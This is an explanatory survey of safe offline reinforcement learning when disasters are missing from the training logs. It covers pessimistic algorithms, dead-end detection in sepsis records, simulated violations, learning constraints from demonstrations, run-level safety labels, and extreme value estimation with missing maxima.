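*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) used a small grid world to show that pessimism can keep a policy safe even when the recorded rewards are wrong. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The log holds 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a run that touches lava. The researchers cut those 400 records short where the agent touches the lava.

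A policy that copied the most common action in each state walked into the lava and scored −1.19. PEVI reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible result. It did the same after the researchers replaced every reward in the log with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with its own negative.

The case with zero rewards shows why. The lava square appears only as the last state of a record, so the log contains no action taken from it, and PEVI gives the square the lowest value allowed, which is −1 when β is zero. The runs that reach the key stay there until step 20 and finish with a value of 0. The lava route is therefore worth −1 and the key route 0, although no recorded reward distinguishes them. PEVI avoids the lava because the records stop there, and in effect it treats every early stop as a failure.

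A pessimistic algorithm acts as if required to stay, over the whole run, where the log has data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Copying the logged actions does not have this effect, because an action can be common in the log and still lead to a place where the records end.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

The same team trained about 16,000 policies on larger problems. The hopper earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and its run ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The logs came from D4RL, a public collection for testing offline learning. The table shows scores for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where an expert scores about 100, with average run lengths in brackets.

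| Source of the hopper log | Logged runs | Copying | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.2 (22) | 3.6 (93) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| One mediocre policy | 44.3 (457) | 53.3 (541) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| A mixture of policies | 15.0 (197) | 26.7 (345) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |

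With negated rewards, the hopper loses points for every step it stays up. After training on the mediocre policy's log, it still stayed up for 998 steps on average, more than twice as long as the runs in that log.

Before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every step on which the hopper fell, so the experiment resembles learning from a log that omits catastrophes. If the falls had remained in the log, marked as real ends, a policy could have stayed within the log by falling. Even with the true rewards, deleting the falls lengthened ATAC's average run from 79 steps to 567 on the log of random actions, though it made little difference on the other two logs.

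This benefit depended on the algorithm. CQL, a widely used method that also has a pessimism setting, scored 85.0 on the mediocre policy's log with the true rewards and 46.3 after the falls were removed. The researchers suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without any real endings. When it was trained on the mixed log with zero rewards, its hopper fell after 25 steps on average.

For each log and type of reward, the researchers tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism, then ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. A team with only a log could not do this and would have to choose β without knowing whether it was high enough.

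### The two conditions

Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on wrong rewards will do nearly as well as the best policy if two conditions hold. They also assume that the log covers the best policy and is large enough.

The first condition is sufficient pessimism. Suppose an algorithm has to do well under every reward function that matches the log, including those that give as little as −R to actions the log lacks. The larger R is, the more a policy can lose by leaving the log. The proof requires R to be at least K/δ + 2, where δ is the tolerance for leaving the log and K is the most a policy could gain by using that tolerance. With a discount of 0.9, K can be as high as 20, so a tolerance of 0.01 could require an R of about 2,000, compared with a largest ordinary reward of 1.

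The second condition is a favourable bias in the data. Among the policies that stay within the log, those that score best on the supplied rewards must also score well on the true rewards. This holds if an optimal policy produced the log. It can also hold for a log of poor behaviour if people cut the bad runs short, because the longest records are then the best ones.

If the log covers only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic policy will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever rewards the log contains. This is the strongest argument that leaving catastrophes out of the log can help, because the omission puts them outside the region where the policy is allowed to go. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use this approach to train a system to avoid harming patients, without first harming any.

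In a test on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, ATAC was trained on logs from which every unsafe step had been deleted. It kept within the safety limit on 9 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, trained on the full logs with the unsafe steps labelled, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six. The limit allowed some unsafe steps in every run, so keeping within it does not show that a policy never entered an unsafe state.

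### Danger inside the log

A log with no recorded harm can still contain unsafe states. Suppose the lava runs had continued for all 20 steps, with the damage left out and every reward set to zero. Both routes would then be complete, so they would differ only in the penalty for rarity. With β = 0.1 and no shared steps, the penalty is 0.1/√400 per step on the lava route, or 0.1 over 20 steps, and 0.1/√100 per step on the key route, or 0.2 over 20 steps. PEVI would choose the lava route because more runs took it.

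Interventions can also make a dangerous action look safe. When a supervisor halts a run, the record stops, and a pessimistic policy can avoid the gap this leaves in the data. But a safety driver who steers a car back into its lane leaves no gap. Suppose drivers correct 200 of 1,000 approaches to a bend, and the log doesn't mark the corrections. The log then shows safe driving after all 1,000 approaches, which suggests no risk. If all 200 cars would otherwise have crashed, the risk without a driver is 20%. The proof assumes that actions have the same consequences in the log as after deployment, which is false here.

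Engineers can restore the gap by marking each takeover and ending the record there. They should not code that ending as a time limit, because the algorithm would then fill the gap with an estimate based on similar states. When a person stopped a robot just short of an obstacle, those similar states might be ones where the robot was moving slowly and had room to brake.

### Leaving the log by accident

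Engineers can fit a policy to a safe log by making the logged actions as probable as possible. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) warns that such a policy may still give some probability to states outside the log, so running it does not strictly guarantee safety. A policy with a 1% chance of leaving the log at each step has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. The researchers use the fitted policy only as a restriction during training.

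For continuous quantities such as steering angles, it is also unclear which actions the log covers. If half the drivers in a log passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learned the average steering angle would drive straight into it. That angle is not well supported by the log, even though it lies between two that are.

The proof shows that the policy is unlikely to leave the log, but it doesn't cover what happens if the policy does. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 5 in a normal run and leaves the log in one run in 100. If the reward for a run that leaves the log is -100, the policy still averages about 4 per run. If it is -1,000, the average is about -5. A team that has never recorded the catastrophe may not know which figure is closer, and so can't tell whether a 1% chance of leaving is acceptable.

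### When the longest records are the worst

The bias in a log can also favour bad behaviour. If engineers stopped recording as soon as an agent reached the key but let failed runs continue to step 20, PEVI with zero rewards would avoid the key for the same reason it avoided the lava. Hospital logs can be biased in this way because patients who recover quickly go home, so the longest records may belong to the sickest. An algorithm that treats discharge as a gap in the data would favour treatments that keep people in hospital.

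Marking a good ending correctly can prevent this. In 15 simulated tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues marked each success as a state in which the robot could remain forever. Without that mark, successful and failed attempts would both last 500 steps, and the favourable bias would generally disappear. But they warn that when the bias in a log conflicts with what the user intends, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

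Some logs have no useful bias in either direction. Falling does not end a run for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, so all its records last 1,000 steps. On a log that mixed mediocre and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true rewards but 41.0 to 46.4 with the wrong ones, less than the 67.9 it would have scored by copying the log. The result was similar but weaker on the mixed hopper log, because that log included many ways of staying up without moving forward well. Varied data improve coverage, but they also make the policy depend more on the rewards, which may be wrong or incomplete.

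Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias by training policies on the three wrong rewards and taking the worst true score. If the best possible score is 100, their measure is 100/(100 − worst score), which gives about 12 for the mediocre hopper log and 1.7 for the half-cheetah log. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three rewards to reject test datasets on which an algorithm would succeed without learning the reward. Both methods require running the policies and scoring them correctly, which may be impossible where a failure would be catastrophic.

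### Methods since 2023

Newer work has not overturned the proof, but some methods for safe offline learning add other protections. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) says that keeping a policy both within the log and below a limit on harm is common and often necessary. Its method learns from safe and unsafe runs with labelled costs. It gives each logged action a weight of exp(λ × (average cost in that state − expected cost of the action)), where λ sets how strongly costs affect the weight. With λ = 1, an action with an expected cost 2 below average gets a weight of about 7.4, and one with an expected cost 2 above average gets about 0.14. If the log omitted every harm, all costs would be zero and all weights would be 1, so this part of the method would copy the log.

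Ni, Derman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, question whether offline learning needs pessimism. They train a policy to maximise its expected reward across many models of the world that are plausible given the data. This worked very well on simple problems with poor-quality logs. But this training gives the policy no general reason to avoid what the log lacks. The policy would avoid an unrecorded catastrophe only if enough of the plausible models included one. For actions that nobody has logged, that depends mainly on what the engineers assumed at the start.

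Pessimism also makes it hard to improve a policy after deployment, because the policy avoids the states where new data would be most useful. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) aims to train policies that do their task while collecting data near the edge of what the log covers. In a log with emergency stops, part of that edge is where supervisors stopped the system because they expected danger.

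## Finding dangerous states when no disaster was recorded

A robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can stop it in 1 metre. It can still stop when it is 1.2 metres from the wall, but at 0.8 metres it will hit the wall whatever it does, although it has not touched anything yet. Suppose a supervisor with a stronger emergency brake halts every robot that gets this close. The log then contains the state at 0.8 metres many times but no collisions, so a policy trained to stay close to the log may return the robot to that state when no supervisor is there.

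A state like this is a dead-end, meaning the catastrophe follows whatever anyone does next. Engineers also call it an infeasible state. The feasible set contains all states from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely. A state that is merely risky still has a way out. If every robot in a log failed to brake at 1.2 metres, all of them would crash, but 1.2 metres would not be a dead-end, because braking would have worked.

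### Carrying danger backwards

If the log contains collisions, an analyst can find the dead-ends by working backwards from them. A collision has a danger of 1 and a safe stop has a danger of 0. Every other state gets its danger from the states that can follow it:

danger(state, action) = average of danger(next state)

danger(state) = lowest danger(state, action) among the available actions

This is the Bellman recursion with harm in place of reward. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a robot that brakes at 1.2 metres sometimes slides to 0.8 metres at almost full speed. It slides in 10% of attempts if it brakes hard and in 50% if it brakes gently. At 3 metres, either kind of braking always works, and continuing without braking leads to the state at 1.2 metres.

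| Distance from the wall | Brake hard | Brake gently | Carry on | Danger of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 m | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The analyst fills in the top row first, because those actions all end in a collision, and then works down. Carrying on from 3 metres has a danger of only 0.1 because the recursion assumes the robot will brake hard at 1.2 metres. The danger of a state is therefore the lowest chance of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from there, and only a state with a danger of 1 is a dead-end.

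The calculation has to start from a recorded bad ending. If the supervisor had halted every robot at 0.8 metres, the log would contain no collisions, so every number in the table would be 0.

### Dead-ends in intensive care

Hospitals record many deaths, and the recursion can start from these. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used it to look for dead-ends among patients with sepsis. They trained one neural network to estimate the lowest achievable chance of death after each treatment. As a check, they trained a second to estimate the highest achievable chance of recovery.

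The researchers argue that records of past treatment are usually too limited to show which treatment is best, but may be enough to show that one is bad. Their rule therefore limits each treatment in proportion to its danger:

probability of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 − danger of that treatment

A policy that follows this rule chooses a treatment with a danger of 80% at most 20% of the time. The rule is better at excluding bad actions than at choosing among good ones. At 1.2 metres from the wall, it would forbid the robot to carry on, but it would also let the robot brake hard at most 90% of the time, even though braking hard is the safest choice. Fatemi and colleagues intend the rule to narrow a doctor's options rather than replace the doctor.

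The data came from MIMIC-III and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The team averaged 44 measurements over four-hour steps and sorted treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. They red-flagged a patient's state if the median treatment had an estimated danger of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. These thresholds are far looser than the 100% danger and 0% chance of recovery that define a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues chose them to keep both false alarms and missed cases low, and they warn against treating a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

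In patients held out from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients received 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag continuously for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The team also followed 151 patients around the time of their first flag, whether red or the more sensitive yellow. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments doctors chose scored below the best fifth of those available. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that better treatments existed. But the scores for the alternatives came from the same networks, and the team had not tested them at another hospital or asked doctors to review them.

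Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) made the warnings more cautious in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and score the treatment by its CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of those outcomes. They also added a pessimism penalty. The study used MIMIC-IV records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died.

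The new method distinguished patients who died from survivors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the 2021 method on the same data. Its warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average. Adding only the pessimism penalty to the 2021 method raised its AUROC to 0.77, so pessimism accounted for much of the improvement. The flags also came earlier for survivors, by a similar margin, so part of the extra warning time comes from a more sensitive alarm.

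Scoring by the worst outcomes can also fail to distinguish a dead-end from a state that is only risky. Suppose a patient either dies or recovers, and the score is the share of deaths among the worst 10% of outcomes. If the chance of death is 5%, an exact calculation gives a score of 50%. If the chance is 10% or more, the score is 100%, so a patient with a 10% risk gets the same score as one whom no treatment could save. The score may still be suitable for early warning.

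### Deaths missing from the record

How much a missing death affects these methods depends on how it is missing. Suppose 100 patients are in a true dead-end and the hospital loses all records of 50 of them. The other 50 all died, so the estimated danger of the dead-end is still 100%. The error appears in the estimates for earlier states. If 200 patients were in an earlier state and half of them went on to the dead-end, the true danger of the earlier state is 50%, but the remaining records show 50 deaths among 150 patients, or 33%.

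Recording a death as a recovery does more damage. Fatemi and colleagues treat discharge from intensive care as recovery, but some patients are discharged because they are dying. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients in the dead-end receive intensive treatment and die in the unit. The other 40 receive comfort care and leave for a hospice, and the log counts them as recovered. The estimated danger is then 100% for intensive treatment and 0% for comfort care. The recursion gives each state the danger of its least dangerous action, so the dead-end gets a danger of 0%, and the error spreads to every state that leads there. Using the median treatment for the flags reduces the error at the last step, but the estimates behind the flags still assume the best later treatment.

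Killian and colleagues follow each patient for 12 to 72 hours and count a death only if it happens within 48 hours of the last observation. A patient who dies three days after the last observation therefore counts as a survivor in their data.

The records can also make a state look like a dead-end when it is not. Fatemi and colleagues count patients as having died even if doctors disconnected their life support or the patients asked to stop treatment. As with the self-confirming forecasts for coma patients, if doctors withdrew support from everyone in a certain state, the recursion would classify that state as a dead-end even if some patients could have recovered.

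If every death were missing from the records, the first network would assign no danger to any treatment, and the second would predict that every patient recovers.

### Simulating the missing disasters

A more recent method, PROCO, is meant for logs that contain few disasters or none. Xue and colleagues, who developed it in 2026, get the bad endings from a written safety rule and a simulator. The method has five steps:

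1. A language model receives a description of the task, including what each variable means, and a safety rule such as "do not touch the obstacles". It writes a cost function, which labels each state safe or unsafe. Its instructions tell it to be stricter than the rule, so it also labels states close to an obstacle as unsafe.
2. PROCO tests the cost function on up to 100 known unsafe examples, all of which it should catch. It also checks that the share of logged states labelled unsafe is within a chosen range. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
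3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state, and together they serve as a simulator.
4. The simulator starts from states in the log and runs the current policy for a few steps, with some random variation in the actions. PROCO keeps the runs that reach an unsafe state and discards the others.
5. A recursion carries danger back from the simulated violations to the states in the log. The policy then learns from the original log, but avoids the states that the recursion marks as infeasible.

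The recursion follows the worst point on the path ahead instead of averaging probabilities. Let h be 1 for an unsafe state and −1 for a safe one. Then:

value(state) = (1 − γ) × h(state) + γ × the larger of h(state) and value(next state)

The next state is the one that follows the best action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If the simulator's networks predict different next states, PROCO uses the worst prediction. A state with a value above zero is infeasible.

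Because of the discount, a doomed state's value is lower the more steps it is from the collision. If γ is 0.9, the value is 0.8 one step before the collision, 0.62 two steps before and 0.06 six steps before. Seven steps before, it is −0.04, so the recursion wrongly marks the state as feasible. If γ is 0.99, the value stays positive for up to 68 steps. The stricter cost function also helps because it starts the unsafe region closer to the doomed states, leaving fewer steps to simulate.

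### What PROCO assumes and achieves

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO will identify every infeasible state if γ is large enough and two assumptions hold. One is that every infeasible state leads to an unsafe state within some fixed number of steps under any policy. The other is that, for every state and action, at least one of the simulator's networks predicts the next state correctly. They say such accuracy is rare in practice, so they also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. It weakens further as the simulator's error grows and as the unsafe state gets further away.

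A log without collisions can still be enough to train such a simulator, because a robot moves the same way just before a collision as it does elsewhere, and the cost function only has to check whether the robot's position overlaps with the obstacle's. The method would have more trouble with a vehicle crossing a frozen lake. If the ice has never broken in the log, the simulator has no basis for predicting that it will, and a rule against breaking the ice would never apply in simulation.

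The team tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks after deleting all unsafe data from the training logs. They added it to three existing methods for safe offline learning. One of these, Koirala and colleagues' LSPC, weights logged actions by their labelled costs.

| Method | Average cost | Average cost with PROCO | Safe tasks | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward | Average reward with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
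| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A policy that simply copied the logs was not safe on any task and had an average cost of 4.44, even though the logs contained only safe states after the disasters were deleted.

PROCO made all three methods much safer, but it cut their rewards by half or more. In one navigation task, CAPS with PROCO had no violations but earned a reward of only 0.02, so it hardly did the task. The safety standard was also loose. A task counted as safe if its runs averaged at most 10 unsafe steps, which would be unacceptable if one unsafe step were a catastrophe.

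Further tests showed that each part of the method matters. Safety fell significantly when the researchers removed the simulator and only relabelled the log with the cost function. Safety was also poor when the language model did not have to be stricter than the rule, or when PROCO did not check the cost function against data. Longer simulations made little difference on the tasks where the simulator was accurate, but reduced safety on the navigation tasks, where it was less accurate. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe policies.

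The check used 100 unsafe examples per task, so these experiments did not test what happens when no violations have been recorded. More importantly, the knowledge that collisions are harmful came from the written rule. PROCO identifies which earlier states lead to a known kind of harm. If the rule and the cost function leave out a hazard, PROCO counts a simulated run through that hazard as safe and discards it.

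### Why nobody went there

When nobody has written down which states are dangerous, engineers can try to infer it from what careful people avoid. But people may also stay out of a state because it is useless to them or because they cannot reach it.

Suppose 40 people each drive a delivery robot across a site, and all take a long route worth 6 points. None takes a shortcut worth 10 points, a detour worth 2 points, or a fourth route behind a locked gate. In a common model of such choices, people pick each permitted route with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.

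If the shortcut were permitted, each driver would choose it over the long route about 98% of the time, and the chance that all 40 would avoid it is practically zero. The shortcut is therefore almost certainly forbidden. If the detour were permitted, each driver would still prefer the long route 98% of the time, so all 40 would avoid the detour with a probability of 48%. If it were forbidden, they would certainly avoid it, so the log only about doubles the odds that the detour is forbidden. The log provides no evidence about the route behind the gate, because nobody could have taken that route whether or not it was permitted.

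Different extra data can help to separate the three explanations:

| Why nobody went there | Data that would help to show this |
|---|---|
| It is dangerous | Failed attempts, runs that people marked as bad, or a written safety rule |
| It is useless | The reward for going there, or records from people with a different goal |
| It is unreachable | A map, or a simulator that shows whether any action leads there |

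Even the conclusion about the shortcut depends on knowing everything the drivers cared about. If they avoided it because it smelled bad, the same calculation would still classify it as forbidden. A hazard none of them knew about would not affect their choices, so they might drive over it 40 times and make it look safe.

### Learning from careful demonstrators

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference. It alternates between guessing the constraints and training a policy that obeys them, until the policy behaves like the demonstrators. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually look for the smallest such set. In the delivery example, that set would forbid the shortcut and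 permit the detour. If the long route later closed, the robot would take the detour without any evidence that it is safe.

SafeQIL, an algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, penalizes unfamiliar states without trying to recover the constraints. It estimates the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones and uses the logarithm of that probability as the penalty. A state with a probability of 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, and one with 90% gets 0.1. The algorithm is also designed to keep the value of an unfamiliar state below that of a similar demonstrated state. This form of pessimism treats dangerous, useless and merely unfamiliar states alike.

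The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and the demonstrators never broke a safety rule. The table shows the average safety cost of each policy, with its reward in brackets. VICRL is an older method that infers the constraints explicitly.

| Task | Human | Standard algorithm, no constraints | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a series of goals | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) |
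| Drive in circles within boundaries | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) |

Both methods cut the cost sharply on three of the four tasks. VICRL did best on the circling task, where the only constraint was a simple boundary, and came close to the people on both safety and reward. No learned policy did so on the other three tasks. On the first task, VICRL did worse than the standard algorithm, partly because it builds on a different algorithm, which had a cost of about 57 to 61 without any constraints. On the last two tasks, SafeQIL and VICRL reduced the cost largely by sacrificing performance on the task.

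These methods also train by acting in the environment. They don't need records of disasters, but they can cause disasters while they learn, so they would need a simulator wherever a single violation is catastrophic.

### A few runs marked as undesirable

People can often recognise a bad run even if they cannot write down the rule it broke. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) used 50 runs marked as undesirable and 200 unmarked runs, some good and some bad. The data included no rewards or costs for individual steps.

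SafeMIL learns a penalty for each action by adjusting the penalties until a group of marked runs has a higher total than a group of unmarked runs. An unmarked run might be as bad as a marked one, but larger groups make the comparison more reliable. If 10% of the unmarked runs are good, a group of eight contains at least one good run 57% of the time, and a group of 128 almost always does. SafeMIL then trains a policy to copy the unmarked runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated penalty.

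The table shows how much each policy's average safety cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true costs. A negative number means the policy was safer than the reference. The last column gives the average for the worst fifth of SafeMIL's runs.

| Task | Copying the unmarked runs | Best other method | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
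| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Drive in circles | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Reach a series of goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Press buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL was much safer than the alternatives when the rule was a speed limit, but about eight times worse than the best alternative on the circling task. Across the six tasks, its median improvement over the best alternative was a factor of 3.7. The last column matters more where harm is irreversible. In the button task, SafeMIL was safer than the reference on average, but its worst runs were far more dangerous than its average run.

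Burnwal and colleagues chose marked runs that earned high rewards, which helps to separate dangerous behaviour from useless behaviour. These runs do the task about as well as good runs, so any other differences are more likely to concern safety.

A later experiment shows what happens without this choice. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) presents a method that allows the unmarked runs to range from safe to very unsafe. Across six tasks, it was about 2.8 times as safe as the best alternative. But when the researchers added low-reward runs to the marked set in two of the tasks, neither OSIL nor any of the comparison methods learned to be safe. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, going in circles or heading in almost any wrong direction, so a small set of marked runs no longer represents one kind of behaviour. The mixed set also contained too few examples of high-cost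 behaviour.

The examples have to cover each kind of danger. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a policy may fail to avoid undesirable behaviour that is missing from the data. In the circling task, OSIL became less safe as they cut the marked runs from 50 to 5, although it still outperformed the alternatives. If a catastrophe were unlike any marked run, collecting more examples of other harms would not add it to the data.

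### One safety label for a whole run

Instead of marking only a few bad runs, people can label many runs as either safe or unsafe. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use such labels to estimate which steps made a run unsafe. Their model splits the probability that a whole run is safe into one factor for each step:

probability that the run is safe = factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor T

Suppose the model estimates that the probability of a run being safe is 1 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and third, and 0.19 after the fourth. The factors are 1, 0.95, 1 and 0.2, so the fourth step accounts for most of the drop. Training adjusts the factors until their product matches the labels. No factor can exceed 1, so a later step cannot make an unsafe run safe again.

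Low and Kumar tested this on 12 simulated tasks in which a run was unsafe if its total cost exceeded 25. Their policies kept the average cost below that limit on every task, although the algorithm was given neither the limit nor the cost of any step. On eight of the tasks, it used an average of about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs. Its reward was usually somewhat lower than that of an algorithm given the true costs and the limit, for instance 2,885 compared with 3,313 on a task with a four-legged robot.

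The researchers trained the policy to keep at least 90% of its runs safe, because they expected a target of 100% to make it too cautious. Training also took up to 10 million steps of trial and error. Both would be serious problems if an unsafe run destroyed the machine.

Blame also tends to be assigned late, and was usually highest in the five steps after the total cost passed the limit. For the robot in front of the wall, these labels would mark the collision rather than the failure to brake at 1.2 metres. The policy's training then has to propagate the danger from the collision back to earlier states, as the recursion does.

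If every run in a log is labelled "safe", the model can match the labels perfectly by setting every factor to 1, and it will find no danger. A team with such a log might instead mark each run that ended in an emergency stop as undesirable or unsafe. In the thousand runs, however, 350 of the 500 stopped runs would have finished safely, so 70% of those marks would be wrong. Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL with some of its marked runs deliberately mislabelled. OSIL still beat the alternatives with 20% of the marks wrong, but its performance declined as they raised the share to 50%, the highest they tried. A model trained on the stops would also miss any danger that the supervisor did not recognise.

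## Estimating extreme harms from smaller ones

Analysts can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to try to estimate the chance of an outcome worse than any on record. To do this, they can use logs of a measured quantity, such as the height of a river or the distance to an obstacle, which show how close a run came to disaster. A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" omits this information. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of readings, and road engineers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses.

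### Maxima and return levels

Suppose a gauge takes a reading every day, and an analyst keeps only the highest reading of each year. As the number of readings per year grows, the distribution of these maxima may settle into a fixed form once the analyst rescales them. If it does, and the form is not just a single value, it must belong to one family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. Simpson and Northrop (2025), in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, give the formula for G(z), the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than z:

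G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ reflects how high a typical yearly maximum is, and the scale σ reflects how much the maxima vary. The shape ξ determines how fast the probability of larger values falls. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and at high levels each tenfold increase in the level divides the chance of exceeding it by about the same factor. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)), and the chance falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ.

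Engineers usually want a return level. The 100-year return level is the height that each year's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding. For a period of r years, it is:

return level = μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/r)]^(−ξ) − 1)

If μ is 10 feet and σ is 2 feet, the 100-year level is 16.0 feet when ξ is −0.2, 19.2 feet when ξ is zero and 25.1 feet when ξ is 0.2. A house at exactly the 100-year level has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years.

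The theorem assumes that the readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, although it extends to many series in which neighbouring readings are related. Its result holds in the limit as the number of readings grows, so the GEV is an approximation for a year of 365 readings.

### Exceedances of a high threshold

Yearly maxima use only one reading a year. The main alternative keeps every value above a high threshold. Under much the same conditions, the amounts by which these values exceed the threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which has the same shape ξ:

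P(exceeding the threshold by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the probability among values that have already passed the threshold. The table gives it for a scale of 1 unit.

| Shape ξ | More than 1 unit above | More than 4 units above | More than 10 units above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 1 in 3,100 | Impossible |
| 0 | 37% | 1 in 55 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 36 |

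Near the threshold, where most of the data lie, the three rows are hard to tell apart. Of 50 exceedances, about 18 would be more than 1 unit above the threshold if ξ were 0, and about 22 if ξ were 0.5. Chance alone often produces a difference of four. Much of the information about ξ comes from the rare largest values, which are also the most likely to be missing from a log.

### The Hill estimator

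For heavy tails, the usual way to estimate ξ is the Hill estimator. The analyst takes the k largest values, divides each by the next largest value after them, which serves as the threshold, and averages the logarithms:

H(k) = average of ln(value / threshold) over the k largest values

Suppose the largest losses in a log are 80, 40 and 20, and the next is 10, which serves as the threshold. Dividing the three largest by 10 gives 8, 4 and 2, and the average of their natural logarithms, 1.39, is the estimate of ξ. Three values are far too few in practice. Many authors instead report the tail index, 1/ξ, which is 0.72 here. The estimated chance that a loss above 10 is also above 100 is 10^(−0.72), or 19%. If the 80 were missing from the log, the estimate of ξ from the other two values would be 1.04, and the estimated chance would be 11%.

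Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, work out the size of this error in large samples. If m of the largest values are missing, the analyst uses the next k, and r is m/k, then:

average of the Hill estimator = ξ × [1 − r × ln(1 + 1/r)]

If as many values are missing as the analyst uses, r is 1 and the estimator returns 1 − ln 2 times the true value, or about 31% of it. The estimate is this low because the analyst sees only a narrow band of the tail. When ξ is 2, the value at rank j is roughly proportional to 1/j². If the top 100 values are missing and the analyst uses ranks 101 to 200, the largest of them is only about four times the threshold, since (200/100)² is 4, and all the larger multiples are missing from the log.

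*Layered Hill estimator for extreme data in clusters* (Kang and Owada, 2024) reports a simulation that can be used to check the formula. Kang and Owada generated 10,000 points with a true ξ of 2, removed some of the most extreme, and applied the estimator to the next 100. The table shows their results converted to the scale of ξ.

| Missing values per 100 used | ξ from the formula | ξ in the simulation | Apparent chance of exceeding the threshold a thousandfold |
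|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1 in 32 |
| 25 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1 in 320 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 in 77,000 |

The last column uses the formula's values. Losing 100 values out of 10,000 makes an extreme event look about 2,400 times rarer than it is. Xu, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Handling missing extremes in tail estimation*, warn that what looks like a 500-year flood may be a 100-year or even a 20-year flood.

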